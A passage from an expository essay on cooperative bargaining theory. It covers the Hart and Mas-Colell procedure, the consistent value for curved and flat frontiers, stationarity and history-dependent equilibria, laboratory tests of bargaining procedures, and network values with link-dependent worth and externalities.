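A vector is on the frontier of V(S) if no member can gain without another losing. Hart and Mas-Colell's general result needs several conditions on the sets V(S). Each set is convex, which is natural if members can agree on lotteries. Each frontier is smooth, meaning it has a single tangent at every point. It is nowhere level, so a member who gives something up can always benefit another. If newcomers join a group and accept 0, the original members can still get whatever they could before.

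The procedure's rules stay the same, except that the proposer now names a payoff vector in V(S). Each responder still accepts an offer equal to what they could expect after a refusal, and the proposer keeps the most that V(S) allows given these offers.

### Two players and a curved frontier

Suppose two linked players share one unit of money, and neither can earn anything alone. Player 1's payoff x is the amount player 1 receives, and player 2's payoff y is the square root of the amount player 2 receives, so the frontier is x + y² = 1. The table gives the payoffs of players 1 and 2, in that order.

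| ρ | Player 1 proposes | Player 2 proposes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.923, 0.277 | 0.308, 0.832 | 0.615, 0.555 |
| 0.9 | 0.731, 0.519 | 0.598, 0.634 | 0.664, 0.576 |
| 0.99 | 0.673, 0.572 | 0.660, 0.583 | 0.667, 0.577 |

To find these numbers, let (x₁, y₁) be player 1's proposal and (x₂, y₂) player 2's. Player 2 must offer player 1 x₂ = ρ(x₁ + x₂)/2, so x₂ = kx₁, where k = ρ/(2 − ρ). Similarly, y₁ = ky₂. The payoffs in the two proposals have the same product, since x₁y₁ = kx₁y₂ = x₂y₂. As ρ approaches 1, so does k, and the proposals converge to the point on the frontier where the product is largest. This is the Nash bargaining solution, here (2/3, 1/√3), or about (0.667, 0.577).

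Player 1 ends up with two thirds of the money. With a breakdown probability of 1%, each responder would give up about 1% of their expected payoff to avoid the risk. For player 1, that is 0.0067 of the money. Player 2's payoff rises with the square root of their money, so a 1% lower payoff means about 2% less money, which is also 0.0067 because player 2 has one third. If they split the money equally, player 2 would concede twice as much as player 1.

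Unlike with transferable utility, the average here depends on ρ. At ρ = 0.9 it lies just inside the frontier, and both players would prefer to receive the Nash solution with certainty. Player 2 dislikes not knowing who will propose, and player 1 does not gain enough from the uncertainty to offset this. The loss disappears only if the two proposals converge, so the result now requires the individual offers to converge.

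The Nash solution is also the limit for larger groups in which only full agreement produces anything. A smooth frontier matters for this result. Kultti and Vartiainen (2009) found in *Multilateral non-cooperative bargaining in a general utility space* that, in a closely related model, all stationary equilibria converge to the Nash solution if the frontier is differentiable but may not if it has kinks.

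### The consistent value with flat frontiers

When smaller groups can also earn something, the simplest case is a hyperplane game. Each group's frontier is flat, as with transferable utility, but the rate at which members can exchange payoffs may differ from group to group. For a group S, the feasible vectors satisfy

Σ λ_i x_i ≤ v(S),

where the sum runs over the members of S and the positive weights λ_i may depend on S. Maschler and Owen (1989), in *The Consistent Shapley Value for Hyperplane Games*, extended the Shapley value to these games. The players again arrive in random order, but each now takes the most that is feasible after the earlier arrivals have received their payoffs. A player's consistent value is the average over all orders.

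In their three-player example, no player can earn anything alone. Players 1 and 2 can reach any payoffs with 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 180, the other two pairs earn nothing, and all three can divide 120. If the order is 1, 2, 3, player 1 gets 0, player 2 gets 180/3 = 60 and player 3 gets 60. If the order is 2, 1, 3, player 2 gets 0, player 1 gets 180/2 = 90 and player 3 gets 30. In the other four orders, the last player gets all 120. That player is player 1 in two of these orders and player 2 in the other two. The consistent value is (55, 50, 15).

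Vidal-Puga reports that Hart and Mas-Colell proved their procedure gives exactly this value in hyperplane games for every ρ below 1. If player 3 left, players 1 and 2 would expect 45 and 30. So at ρ = 0.9, player 1 proposes (61.5, 45, 13.5), player 2 proposes (49.5, 57, 13.5) and player 3 proposes (54, 48, 18). The average of these proposals is (55, 50, 15). Averaging points on a flat frontier gives another point on the frontier, so uncertainty about the proposer causes no loss.

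The name "consistent" refers to a test that each pair can apply to its own payoffs. Players 1 and 2 have 105 between them and could earn nothing separately, so they might think that each should have 52.5, which would reduce player 1's payoff by 2.5. The same reasoning for players 1 and 3, taking into account what each could earn with player 2, would raise player 1's payoff by 2.5, to 57.5. Maschler and Owen showed that such corrections always cancel out for every player.

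Balanced contributions now hold only in total. Player 1 contributes 50 to player 2 and 15 to player 3, while player 2 contributes 55 to player 1 and player 3 contributes 10 to player 1. Player 1 therefore gives and receives a total of 65, but players 1 and 2 contribute unequal amounts to each other. When groups exchange payoffs at different rates, equal totals in every group no longer imply equal contributions within every pair.

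Myerson's 1980 theorem, which also covers games without transferable utility, requires equality for each pair and gives (52, 52, 16) in this example. The procedure therefore does not provide a foundation for Myerson's rule in its full generality. One reason to prefer the procedure's result is that rescaling a player's payoffs does not change how the money is divided, because each player compares only their own payoffs. Equal gains would depend on the scale. In the curved two-player example, they would mean a payoff of about 0.618 each, with 0.38 of the money going to player 2. Doubling all of player 2's payoff numbers would not change player 2's preferences, but it would reduce player 2's share under equal gains to 0.17.

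### Curved frontiers in general

For smooth frontiers, we define the consistent value using the flat case. We choose a payoff vector on each group's frontier and replace the frontier with its tangent hyperplane at that vector, which gives a hyperplane game. The chosen vectors are a consistent value of the original game if each one is its group's consistent value in the hyperplane game.

In the two-player example, the tangent at the Nash solution is x + 1.155y = 1.333. Whoever arrives second takes everything, so the two orders of arrival give (1.333, 0) and (0, 1.155). Their average, (0.667, 0.577), is the Nash solution, which therefore passes the test.

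A consistent value always exists under the conditions above, but there may be more than one. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that if the payoffs in stationary equilibria converge as ρ approaches 1, their limit is a consistent value. They also claim that, within a certain class of variations on their procedure, any that yields the Shapley value with transferable utility must yield the consistent value in general. This does not make the consistent value the only reasonable one, since rules outside that class can yield the Shapley value with transferable utility but a different value in general.

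### Bargaining with a deadline

With a deadline, we can solve the game backwards from the last round, so we don't need to assume stationary strategies. *Finite Horizon Bargaining and the Consistent Field* (Gomes, Hart and Mas-Colell, 1999) studies the procedure with at most T rounds, after which everyone gets 0. As T grows and ρ approaches 1, the outcome depends on ρ^T, which is approximately the chance that nobody has left by the last round if every offer fails.

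In the curved two-player example, the payoffs approach about (0.630, 0.608) if ρ^T tends to 1, which means the deadline matters much more than the risk of a breakdown. They approach about (0.654, 0.588) if ρ^T tends to 1/2, and the Nash solution if it tends to 0. With transferable utility or flat frontiers, the payoffs approach the consistent value when ρ^T tends to 0. In all these cases where ρ^T tends to 0, a long deadline leads to the same prediction as stationary strategies.

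This can fail with three players and a curved frontier. In an example by Gomes and colleagues, the first player in each of the pairs (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 1) would get 14 and the second would get 9. One consistent value gives each player 10 when all three bargain. But for certain curvatures of the full group's frontier, expectations that start slightly away from (10, 10, 10) do not move towards it as we work back from the deadline, and can instead follow a closed loop around it. The equilibrium payoffs can then converge to a point on the loop that is not a consistent value, even if ρ^T tends to 0.

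The example needs a carefully chosen frontier, so we cannot infer from it how often this happens. But it means we cannot justify the stationary prediction in general by treating a negotiation with no deadline as the limit of negotiations with later and later deadlines.

### Calvo's single payoff

A separate difficulty is that a game can have several consistent values. *Single NTU-value solutions* (Calvo, 2004) gives the example of two people who each claim 75 from an estate of 100. Either would receive 75 if the other did not go to court. If both claims succeed, each receives 50. The claimants can also agree to present only one claim as valid, which gives that person 75 and the other nothing, or agree on a lottery among the possible outcomes. The three consistent values are (56.25, 37.5), (37.5, 56.25) and (50, 50). A coin toss between the first two would give each claimant 46.875 on average,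 less than the 50 each receives under the third.

Calvo states that the original procedure cannot approach (50, 50), but a symmetric equilibrium of that procedure does approach it. At ρ = 0.9, the proposer keeps about 46.6 and offers about 51.7. These average 49.1, so a responder who refuses can expect 0.9 × 49.1 + 0.1 × 75, which is also about 51.7. Both payoffs approach 50 as ρ approaches 1. The procedure does not determine which of the three outcomes will occur.

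Calvo's solution changes what happens after a breakdown. A randomly chosen active player makes a final offer and leaves only if someone refuses it. In the estate example, the final offer must give the other claimant 75, which leaves the proposer with 0. Before the proposer is chosen, each claimant therefore expects 37.5 from a breakdown. Since (37.5, 37.5) is feasible, the claimants now bargain over how to improve on it. As ρ approaches 1, their agreement approaches (50, 50), the Nash solution measured from (37.5, 37.5).

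The same construction works for larger groups, starting with the smallest, and always leads to a single payoff vector in the limit if the frontiers are smooth. If the frontiers are flat, the average of the final offers is already on the frontier, so no agreement can improve on it for everyone. The result is therefore the consistent value, which is the Shapley value when utility is transferable.

But Calvo also notes that the rule's result generally differs from the Nash solution when only full agreement produces anything. In the curved two-player example, the final offers would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), which average (0.5, 0.5). The Nash solution measured from that average is about (0.631, 0.608), compared with (0.667, 0.577) when measured from (0, 0). So Calvo's rule must fall outside the class covered by Hart and Mas-Colell's claim. It seems most useful for recommending a procedure, since a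 prediction of what people will do may reasonably include several outcomes.

### Groups whose members are not all connected

On a network, a connected group keeps its set V(S). If a group has several components, its members can combine any feasible vector for one component with any feasible vector for another, but they cannot exchange payoffs between components. Its feasible set is therefore the product of the components' sets:

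V^g(S) = V(C₁) × … × V(C_k).

These products are convex if the original sets are. They also meet the monotonicity condition if zero payoffs are always feasible and separate groups that join can still reach any combination of their earlier payoffs.

But the products do not meet the other two conditions. Suppose players 1 and 3 have no link and can earn 0.2 and 0.1 alone. Their feasible set has a corner at (0.2, 0.1), where the tangent is not unique, and its sides are level because player 1 cannot help player 3 by accepting less. Every network with a missing link has such a pair, so Hart and Mas-Colell's general theorem applies directly only to complete networks.

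When utility cannot be transferred and components have to bargain together, equilibrium payoffs may not be unique. Suppose there are two separate pairs, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, each with the frontier x + y² = 1, and ρ = 0.9. When player 3 proposes, players 1 and 2 would accept their usual expected payoffs of (0.664, 0.576), but player 3 could offer them (0.667, 0.577) and be no worse off. There is also an equilibrium in which the players expect this more generous offer, and the expected payoffs of players 1 and 2 are slightly higher. With transferable utility, payoffs were unique because player 3 would have kept any surplus.

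Separate bargaining avoids the difficulty. A proposer in component C then chooses only from V(C), which has a smooth frontier. The same is true of each piece if C breaks up, so nobody ever has to choose a point on the frontier of a product. As ρ approaches 1, the proposals in C differ from their average by amounts proportional to 1 − ρ, so we can replace the frontier near them with its tangent. Averaging over proposers then gives, for each player i in C,

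Σ_{j≠i} λ_i [ a_i(C) − a_i(C\j) ] = Σ_{j≠i} λ_j [ a_j(C) − a_j(C\i) ],

where the weights λ describe the tangent at the limiting payoffs. This is the same condition that characterises the consistent value, but it now requires smooth frontiers only for connected groups.

We can apply it to the majority game with links 1–2 and 2–3. Suppose player 2's payoff is the square root of their money, and the other players' payoffs equal their money. In a pair, player 2 gets one third of the money, as before. When all three bargain, let each end player's payoff be x and player 2's payoff be y. The frontier is 2x + y² = 1, and the condition for player 1 becomes x = 2y² − 2y/√3. The solution is x ≈ 0.230 and y ≈ 0.734, so player 2 receives about 54% of the money and each end player 23%. If all payoffs were in money, the Myerson value would give player 2 two thirds. Player 2 still benefits from the middle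 position, but concedes more to avoid the risk of losing it.

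## Equilibria that depend on history, and play in the laboratory

If players can reward and punish one another for past offers, the Hart and Mas-Colell procedure may have many equilibria. Krishna and Serrano studied which payoffs are possible without stationarity in games with transferable utility. They covered small and large values of ρ in general, and every ρ in symmetric games, where a group's worth depends only on its size. According to Serrano's summary, the Shapley value remains the only subgame perfect payoff if ρ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of players. This limit is 1 for two players, so their payoffs are always unique, but it is 1/2 for three players and 1/9 for ten.

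### Rewarding a refusal

To see where the limit comes from, suppose three players can share 1 and no smaller group can earn anything. This game is the same on every connected network, and the Myerson value gives each player 1/3. But if ρ is at least 1/2, there is also an equilibrium in which everyone proposes to give player 1 the whole unit.

Suppose player 2 deviates and asks for a positive amount. The responder with the smaller offer then refuses, and from then on everyone proposes to give the whole unit to that responder. The smaller of the two offers must be below 1/2, whereas refusing is worth ρ × 1, so the responder does better by refusing. Player 2 gets nothing and has no reason to deviate. The players treat any later deviation in the same way, and similar strategies can support any other division. With n players, the smallest of the n − 1 offers is below 1/(n − 1), which explains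 the limit. (In this game the strategies already work when ρ is exactly 1/2, so uniqueness requires a slightly lower value.)

A high breakdown probability makes the reward too small. At ρ = 0.4, a promise of the whole unit is worth only 0.4 to someone who refuses. A proposer can therefore offer each responder slightly more than 0.4, be sure of an agreement and keep almost 0.2. Since each player proposes a third of the time, everyone's expected payoff in any equilibrium is at least about 0.067, and therefore at most about 0.867. The largest credible reward is then worth less than 0.35 to someone who refuses, so a proposer can keep more. Repeating the argument narrows the range of equilibrium payoffs to 1/3.

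### What each player can guarantee

History matters less when smaller groups can earn something. With three players, anyone can refuse every offer and demand everything when proposing until somebody leaves. If nobody gives in, each of the three is equally likely to be the one who leaves, and the payoffs of the remaining pair are unique. A player can therefore guarantee the average of 0 and their Shapley values in the two possible pairs. By the recursion for the Shapley value, this average equals the player's Shapley value in the three-player game minus a third of their marginal contribution to the other two.

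In the majority game with all three links, this guarantee is (0 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 1/3. The three guarantees add up to the whole unit, so nobody can get more than 1/3. The prediction in this game therefore holds for every ρ, even without stationarity.

Without link 1–3, an end player earns something only if the other end player leaves, so each end player can guarantee 1/6. Player 2 can guarantee 1/3. These guarantees leave 1/3 of the unit undetermined, and the stationary equilibrium gives all of it to player 2. The Myerson value of (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) therefore gives player 2 the most, and the end players the least, that they can get in any subgame perfect equilibrium.

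At ρ = 0.9, player 2 can do much worse. The table shows three more patterns of offers, with the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| Pattern | Player 1 proposes | Player 2 proposes | Player 3 proposes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.30, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.35, 0.35, 0.30 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Favours player 1 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 | 0.55, 0.30, 0.15 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 | 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 |
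| Favours player 3 | 0.15, 0.35, 0.50 | 0.15, 0.30, 0.55 | 0.20, 0.35, 0.45 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 |

Suppose the players begin with the equal pattern, which has the same offers as the majority game with all three links. Player 2 might try to keep 0.36 and offer each end player 0.32. If a refusal did not change the pattern, an end player would expect only 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.30 from refusing and would accept. But suppose the players understand that, whenever player 2 asks for more than 0.30, the end player with the lower offer (player 1 if the offers are equal) refuses and the group switches to the pattern that favours that player. Refusing is then worth 0.9 × 1/2 = 0.45 to that player. To avoid a refusal, player 2 would have to offer both end players 0.45 and could keep only 0.10. After a refusal, player 2 expects 0.30, which is no more than the original plan gave. No such threat is needed against the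 end players, because as proposers they already keep the most that the other two will accept.

These strategies work if 1 − ρ ≤ ρ/3, that is, if ρ is at least 3/4. The possible payoffs then include every division of the unit that gives each player their guarantee. Below 3/4, the Myerson value is the only subgame perfect payoff on the path. To prove this, let m be the lowest payoff that player 2 can get in any equilibrium. An end player can get at most 5/6 − m, so player 2 can keep at least 1 − 2ρ(5/6 − m) as proposer. When an end player proposes, player 2 can get at least ρm + (1 − ρ)/2 by refusing. Averaging over proposers gives

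(m − 2/3)(1 − 4ρ/3) ≥ 0.

If ρ is below 3/4, the second factor is positive and m cannot be less than 2/3.

The equal pattern also shows that Myerson's fairness condition depends on stationarity when ρ is high. If the players share equally on the path, cutting link 2–3 would lower player 3's payoff from 1/3 to 0 but raise player 2's from 1/3 to 1/2.

Component efficiency can also fail if unconnected players bargain together. Suppose the only link is 1–2, those two can earn 1, and player 3 is isolated and can earn nothing. If all three bargain together, players 1 and 2 can each guarantee themselves only 1/6. At ρ = 0.9, some equilibrium gives player 3 a payoff of 2/3, because a responder who expects a reward for refusing would reject any proposal that gave player 3 less. If each component bargains separately, players 1 and 2 get 1/2 each at every ρ. I think this is the best reason for separate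 bargaining.

### Is stationarity a reasonable assumption?

Setting ρ close to 1 brings individual deals close to the Myerson value but also allows other equilibria. On the path at ρ = 0.7, average payoffs are unique, but player 2 gets 0.77 as proposer and 0.62 otherwise. At ρ = 0.99, player 2's payoff in the stationary equilibrium hardly depends on who proposes, but other equilibria give player 2 an average of only 1/3. The conflict is worse in large groups. For ten players, Krishna and Serrano's general guarantee of uniqueness requires a rejected proposer to leave with probability at least 8/9.

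*On the Non-Cooperative Foundations of Cooperative Bargaining* makes a similar objection to results that rely on vanishing discounting. When discounting hardly matters, subgame perfect equilibria can support any individually rational payoffs, and the analyst would need too much information to pick out the "correct" one.

Stationarity is usually defended on the grounds that it keeps strategies simple. The history-dependent equilibrium on the path, by contrast, requires all three players to agree on what counts as a deviation and whom to reward for refusing. It also requires player 3 to accept a fall from 1/3 to 1/6 when player 2 makes a greedy offer and player 1 refuses it, even though player 3 did nothing wrong.

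But player 1 doesn't need much confidence in the understanding to refuse. If player 2 asks for more than 0.30, the lower of the other two offers is below 0.35. A refusal is worth 0.45 if the others honour the understanding and 0.30 if they go back to equal division, so a one-in-three chance that they honour it is enough. People who negotiate with one another regularly may well have such understandings, so stationarity seems more plausible for strangers who meet once.

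Ambrus and Lu (2013) give some further support for focusing on stationary payoffs with transferable utility. They study a related model with a deadline and offers at random moments. A subgame perfect equilibrium of their model can be approximated by those of nearby models with separate rounds only if past offers don't matter in it. However, this result applies to negotiations that must end at a known time.

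Stationarity alone doesn't guarantee unique payoffs either. Evdokimov (2026), in *Multiplicity and Uniqueness of Stationary Expected Payoffs in Coalitional Bargaining*, lets proposers choose which group to form and ends the game once a group agrees. In one example with three players, adding players to a group always raises its worth and there is no delay, yet more than one set of stationary payoffs is possible. Hart and Mas-Colell's result therefore also depends on the rule that every active player must agree.

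### Two procedures in the laboratory

Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues (2022), in *An experiment on the Nash program*, compared the procedure with Eyal Winter's demand commitment game, in which players state what they want for themselves instead of proposing a full division. A randomly chosen player announces a demand and names the next speaker. When a player and some of the earlier speakers can together earn enough to meet all their demands, that player can form the group at once, and the others continue without them. If the last speaker's demand can't be met this way, the remaining players earn only what they can alone.

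Winter's result applies to strictly convex games. In equilibrium, each player demands their marginal contribution to those who have not yet spoken, and the full group forms. Payoffs again average to the Shapley value.

The Hart and Mas-Colell procedure and Winter's game can still lead to different deals. In an example from the paper, players 1, 2 and 3 can earn 20, 20 and 30 alone. Players 1 and 2 can earn 45 together, players 1 and 3 can earn 55, players 2 and 3 can earn 60, and all three can earn 100. If player 1 goes first, they get 100 − 60 = 40 in both procedures. With ρ = 0, the Hart and Mas-Colell procedure gives players 2 and 3 the Shapley values of their two-player game, 25 and 35. In Winter's game, if player 2 speaks next, players 2 and 3 get 30 each.

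In the experiment, 176 students at Osaka University took part, 80 in the Hart and Mas-Colell procedure and 96 in Winter's game. They played each of four cooperative games twice, in groups of four, with new groups and roles in each round. In the first game, the Shapley values were about 22, 24, 24 and 30. In the second, player 1 contributed nothing to any coalition, and the values were about 0, 28, 31 and 41. The third game was the sum of these two, and the fourth doubled the worth of every coalition in the first. A rejected proposer always left, so ρ was 0. Since this is below 1/3, the limit for four players, history-dependent equilibria cannot explain any departure from the predicted payoffs.

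In theory, both procedures always lead to full cooperation. In the laboratory, the full group formed in 61.9% of cases under the Hart and Mas-Colell procedure and in 40.1% under Winter's. In the game with a player who contributed nothing, these figures also count agreements among the other three. Winter's procedure failed mostly because players formed a smaller group before everyone had spoken.

Among groups that cooperated fully, payoffs were closer to the Shapley value under Winter's procedure. In three of the four games, no player's average payoff under that procedure differed significantly from the value. Under the Hart and Mas-Colell procedure, the average payoffs of at least three of the four players differed significantly from the value in every game, and payoffs were generally closer to an equal split than to the equilibrium offers. But this comparison excludes most of the groups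 that used Winter's procedure. Across all groups, average payoffs under both procedures differed from the Shapley value. The overall distance was somewhat smaller under the Hart and Mas-Colell procedure, though the difference was only marginally significant.

First proposers under the Hart and Mas-Colell procedure took, on average, only about 35% of the gap between their Shapley value and their marginal contribution to the others. For player 1 in the first game, whose Shapley value is 22 and marginal contribution is 40, this would mean asking for about 28. Players who contributed nothing asked for an average of 35 out of 100 when they proposed first, instead of the predicted 0. They also received positive payoffs on average, whereas in Winter's game they got nothing. Chessa and colleagues suggest that people feel uncomfortable offering someone zero but are willing to refuse that person's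 demand for more.

Chessa and colleagues also found that proposals became more equal after players had seen less equal ones fail. This is hard to reconcile with strategies that ignore past offers, although players may have been learning what others would accept. One weakness of the comparison is that the Winter sessions took place in early 2019, while the researchers repeated the Hart and Mas-Colell sessions in early 2022 because the first ones did not follow the rules precisely.

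Two later papers from the group suggest that behaviour depends less on the details of the rules than the theory predicts, but that it depends on how rigid the rules are. *An experiment on demand commitment bargaining* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2022) compared a one-period version of Winter's game with two-period versions that had low or high costs of delay. Outcomes were similar across the versions, although the theory predicted differences. *An experimental Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) found that less structured bargaining led to full cooperation significantly more often, whether players made offers or demands.

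### Evidence about networks

Nobody seems to have tested the Hart and Mas-Colell procedure on a network in a laboratory. The closest evidence on payoffs may be a 1977 experiment by Keith Murnighan and Alvin Roth, in which a monopolist could cooperate with either of two weaker players, so the worths had the same structure as those on the path. According to Chessa and colleagues, results across the communication and information conditions were close to the Shapley value overall, though players often tended towards an equal split. That is encouraging for the Myerson value on the path, but the monopolist's position came from the worths, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone removes a link.

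Gary Bolton and colleagues varied the communication structure in a 2003 experiment on coalition bargaining. Players with weak alternatives did better when communication was restricted, especially if messages could pass through them, while players with strong alternatives did better when everyone could communicate publicly. These results support the idea that a middle position is valuable, but they do not support the specific value that Myerson's rule gives it.

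A direct test would keep the worths fixed and compare bargaining with and without a link. In the majority game, for example, removing link 1–3 should lower the average payoffs of players 1 and 3 from 1/3 to 1/6 each. The interpretation of the results would depend on ρ. At ρ = 0, player 2 should take everything when proposing on the remaining path, but the Osaka results suggest that people would neither make nor accept such an offer. At ρ = 0.9, the predicted offers are less extreme, but equal average payoffs would still be consistent with subgame perfection. At ρ = 0.7, equal payoffs would contradict it, at least for players who care only about their own earnings.

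## When worth depends on the links themselves

In Myerson's model, links determine only who can cooperate. Three connected players earn v({1,2,3}) whether they have two links or three. But a link may cost money to maintain or take time away from other links. *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks* (Jackson and Wolinsky, 1996) therefore assigns a worth, w(g), to the network itself, so the same players may produce more or less depending on how they are linked.

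One of their examples concerns researchers who write papers in pairs. Each researcher divides one unit of time equally among their projects. If researchers i and j have n_i and n_j projects, each of them gains

1/n_i + 1/n_j + 1/(n_i n_j)

from their joint project. The first two terms are the time the two put in, and the third is a benefit from working together that shrinks as they take on other projects. Two researchers with a single project gain 3 each, or 6 in total. Three researchers produce 8 on a path but only 7.5 if all three pairs collaborate, because the extra project leaves less time for the other two.

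### Bargaining over a fixed network

Suppose that players without links earn nothing and that w(g) is the sum of the worths of the components. An active set S then divides w(g|S), the worth of the links among its own members. For a fixed network g, this is an ordinary coalitional game, and the theorem of Hart and Mas-Colell applies if

w(g|S) ≥ w(g|(S\i)) for every group S and every member i.

Each player's expected payoff is then their Shapley value in this game. Jackson and Wolinsky proved that this is the only component-efficient and fair allocation rule in their setting, so the procedure also gives their version of the Myerson value.

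The condition requires that no player reduces the total, though a link may. The three researchers meet it because together they produce 7.5, more than the 6 that any pair would produce alone, even though they would produce 8 with one link fewer. The condition fails if a seventh researcher works with every member of three separate pairs. The pairs produce 18 by themselves, but the total falls to 16.5 with the newcomer, who takes half of each member's time. The newcomer would rather make offers that fail, like the connecting player who lowers the total in the earlier example, so the procedure does not give the Myerson value here.

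An example with simpler numbers shows the same pattern as the three-researcher example. One link is worth 1, two links are worth 1.5 and all three are worth 1.2. On the triangle, each player expects 0.4 by symmetry. At ρ = 0.9, the proposer offers each responder 0.41 and keeps 0.38, because each responder would get 0.5 if the proposer left. On the path with links 1–2 and 2–3, the recursion gives each end player (1.5 − 1 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 1/3 and player 2 (1.5 − 0 + 1/2 + 1/2)/3 = 5/6.

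If the players receive these amounts and can still add links, they will not stay on the path. Players 1 and 3 would each gain 1/15 by linking, although their link reduces the total by 0.3. Jackson and Wolinsky call a network pairwise stable if nobody gains by cutting a link and no two players can add one that benefits at least one of them without hurting the other. They proved that if a rule is component efficient and ignores the players' names, then in some cases none of the most productive networks is stable under it.

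Their proof uses worths such as 1, 1.1 and 1 for networks with one, two and three links. The middle player on a path could cut a link and get 1/2, so that player must get at least 1/2 on the path. This leaves at most 0.3 for each end player, less than the 1/3 each would get on the triangle. With worths of 1, 1.5 and 1.2, giving each player 0.5 would make the path stable, but the Myerson value does not divide the path's worth equally.

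### Letting the proposer choose the links

Jackson objects that the Myerson value ignores other networks the players could have formed, and this objection applies here too. On the path, players 1 and 3 together get 2/3, although they could earn 1 by linking with each other and leaving player 2 out. If they can still form that link, it is hard to see why they would accept 2/3.

We can change the procedure so that an offer names a set of links as well as payoffs. Suppose first that the proposer may only drop existing links. An active set S can then earn the worth of the best network inside g|S. On the triangle, that worth is 1.5 for all three players and 1 for any pair, so each player's value is 0.5. A responder who refuses also expects 0.5, whether or not the proposer leaves, so every proposer offers 0.5 to both of the others at every ρ. The proposer does not care which link to drop, since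 the middle player gets no more than the others.

If the offer may also add links, it no longer matters which links the players start with. The table lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order. In the last column, all three bargain together even if they are not connected at first.

| Links at the start | Links are fixed | Offers may drop links | Offers may drop or add links |
|---|---|---|---|
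| 1–2 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| 1–2 and 2–3 | 1/3, 5/6, 1/3 | 1/3, 5/6, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |
| All three | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 |

Letting players drop links prevents the waste on the triangle but does not help the end players on the path. Two groups could therefore finish with the same two links and the same total of 1.5 but divide it differently, because one group started with a third link that it could drop.

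Choosing links as part of the offer also removes the need for a separate monotonicity condition. A larger group can form every network that a smaller group can, so its best network is worth at least as much. For example, the three pairs of researchers could accept the seventh into the agreement and drop all of that person's links.

The last column matches the *player-based flexible network rule*, which Jackson proposed as an alternative to the Myerson value. On the most productive networks, this rule gives each player the Shapley value of the game in which a group earns the worth of the best network it could form. Each player therefore gets 0.5 on the path. On other networks, the rule scales these payoffs down in proportion to the network's total worth, so each player gets 0.4 on the triangle and 1/3 with a single link, even the player who has no link.

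The procedure does not support this scaling, because the players never agree on an inefficient network. Jackson also describes proportional scaling as only one natural possibility. He needs an assumption of this kind because a rule for dividing worth should cover every network that might form, including inefficient ones.

Jackson also has a link-based flexible rule, which divides the worth among links, then splits each link's share between the two players it connects. Suppose a network is worth 1 if it consists of link 1–2, link 2–3 or both, and nothing otherwise. The link-based rule gives (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), while the player-based rule gives (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The procedure leads to the player-based division because a refusal can remove a player but not an individual link.

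The choice between fixed and flexible links depends on what the parties can put in a contract. If the links are roads or family ties, the fixed version seems right. Research teams or firms can usually settle in one agreement who will work with whom and how to share the proceeds, so I think Jackson's criticism is convincing there.

### Effects on other components

A link can also affect players who are not connected to it. Casajus and colleagues illustrate this with competing firms that may form cartels. With suitable numbers, three separate firms in their model earn 9 each. If firms 1 and 2 form a cartel, they sell less and the price rises. The cartel earns 16 in total, but firm 3 also earns 16 without doing anything. Economists call such an effect an externality. To allow for it, let w(C, g) be the worth of component C in network g. This worth may now depend on links outside C.

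Navarro (2007) proved in *Fair allocation in networks with externalities* that exactly one rule is component efficient and fair, whatever the externalities. Huettner proved in April 2026 that exactly one rule is component efficient and has balanced contributions between linked players. The two rules can differ when there are externalities, but otherwise both are the rule of Jackson and Wolinsky.

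In Huettner's example, player 3's component earns 1 whenever players 1 and 2 are connected, and nobody earns anything otherwise. The links are 1–2 and 1–3. If players 1 and 3 cut their link, players 1 and 2 are still connected, so player 3 keeps 1 and player 1 gets 0. Under fairness, player 3 must therefore get 1 more than player 1. Cutting link 1–2 would leave everyone with 0, so players 1 and 2 must get the same. The payoffs add up to 1, so Navarro's rule gives (0, 0, 1).

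Balanced contributions is based on a larger threat, that a player withdraws from all their links. If player 1 withdrew from both links, players 1 and 2 would no longer be connected and player 3 would get 0. If player 3 withdrew, player 1 would also get 0. Players 1 and 3 must therefore get the same payoff, and the same argument applies to players 1 and 2. Huettner's rule gives each player 1/3.

Navarro's rule also has an explicit formula, which *A Sensitive Flexible Network Approach* (Navarro, 2008) applies to several three-player networks. The formula breaks the worths down into simple parts. Each part goes to the component that contains a particular group, provided that certain other players are connected. The group's members share the part equally, and the players who must be connected get nothing. Huettner's example has a single part, which belongs to player 3.

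Without link 1–3, both rules give player 3 the whole unit, because player 3 is then a separate component. Adding the link therefore reduces player 3's payoff by two thirds of the unit under Huettner's rule. Player 1 could hurt player 3 by withdrawing with or without the link, but they can bargain over that threat only if they are linked. This reduction makes sense if the link already exists. But if player 3 could refuse the link, we would not expect it to form, which is Jackson's objection again in another setting.

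### Balance on links but not between all connected players

Huettner requires balanced contributions only between linked players, and this restriction is necessary. Suppose player 4 stands between players 1 and 3, so the links are 1–2, 1–4 and 3–4. Player 3's component still earns 1 whenever players 1 and 2 are connected. If player 4 withdrew, player 3 would be alone and keep the whole unit. Balance on link 3–4 therefore requires player 3 to get 1 more than player 4. Balance on the other two links requires players 1, 2 and 4 to get the same, so the payoffs of players 1 to 4 are (0, 0, 1, 0).

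Every link is now balanced, but players 1 and 3 are not balanced with each other. Player 1's presence raises player 3's payoff from 0 to 1, while player 3's presence does not change player 1's payoff.

To see where this comes from, let X_i(g) be player i's payoff and define the imbalance between two players as

B_ij(g) = [X_i(g) − X_i(g − j)] − [X_j(g) − X_j(g − i)].

For any three players i, j and k, simple cancellation shows that

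B_ij(g) + B_jk(g) + B_ki(g) = B_ij(g − k) + B_jk(g − i) + B_ki(g − j).

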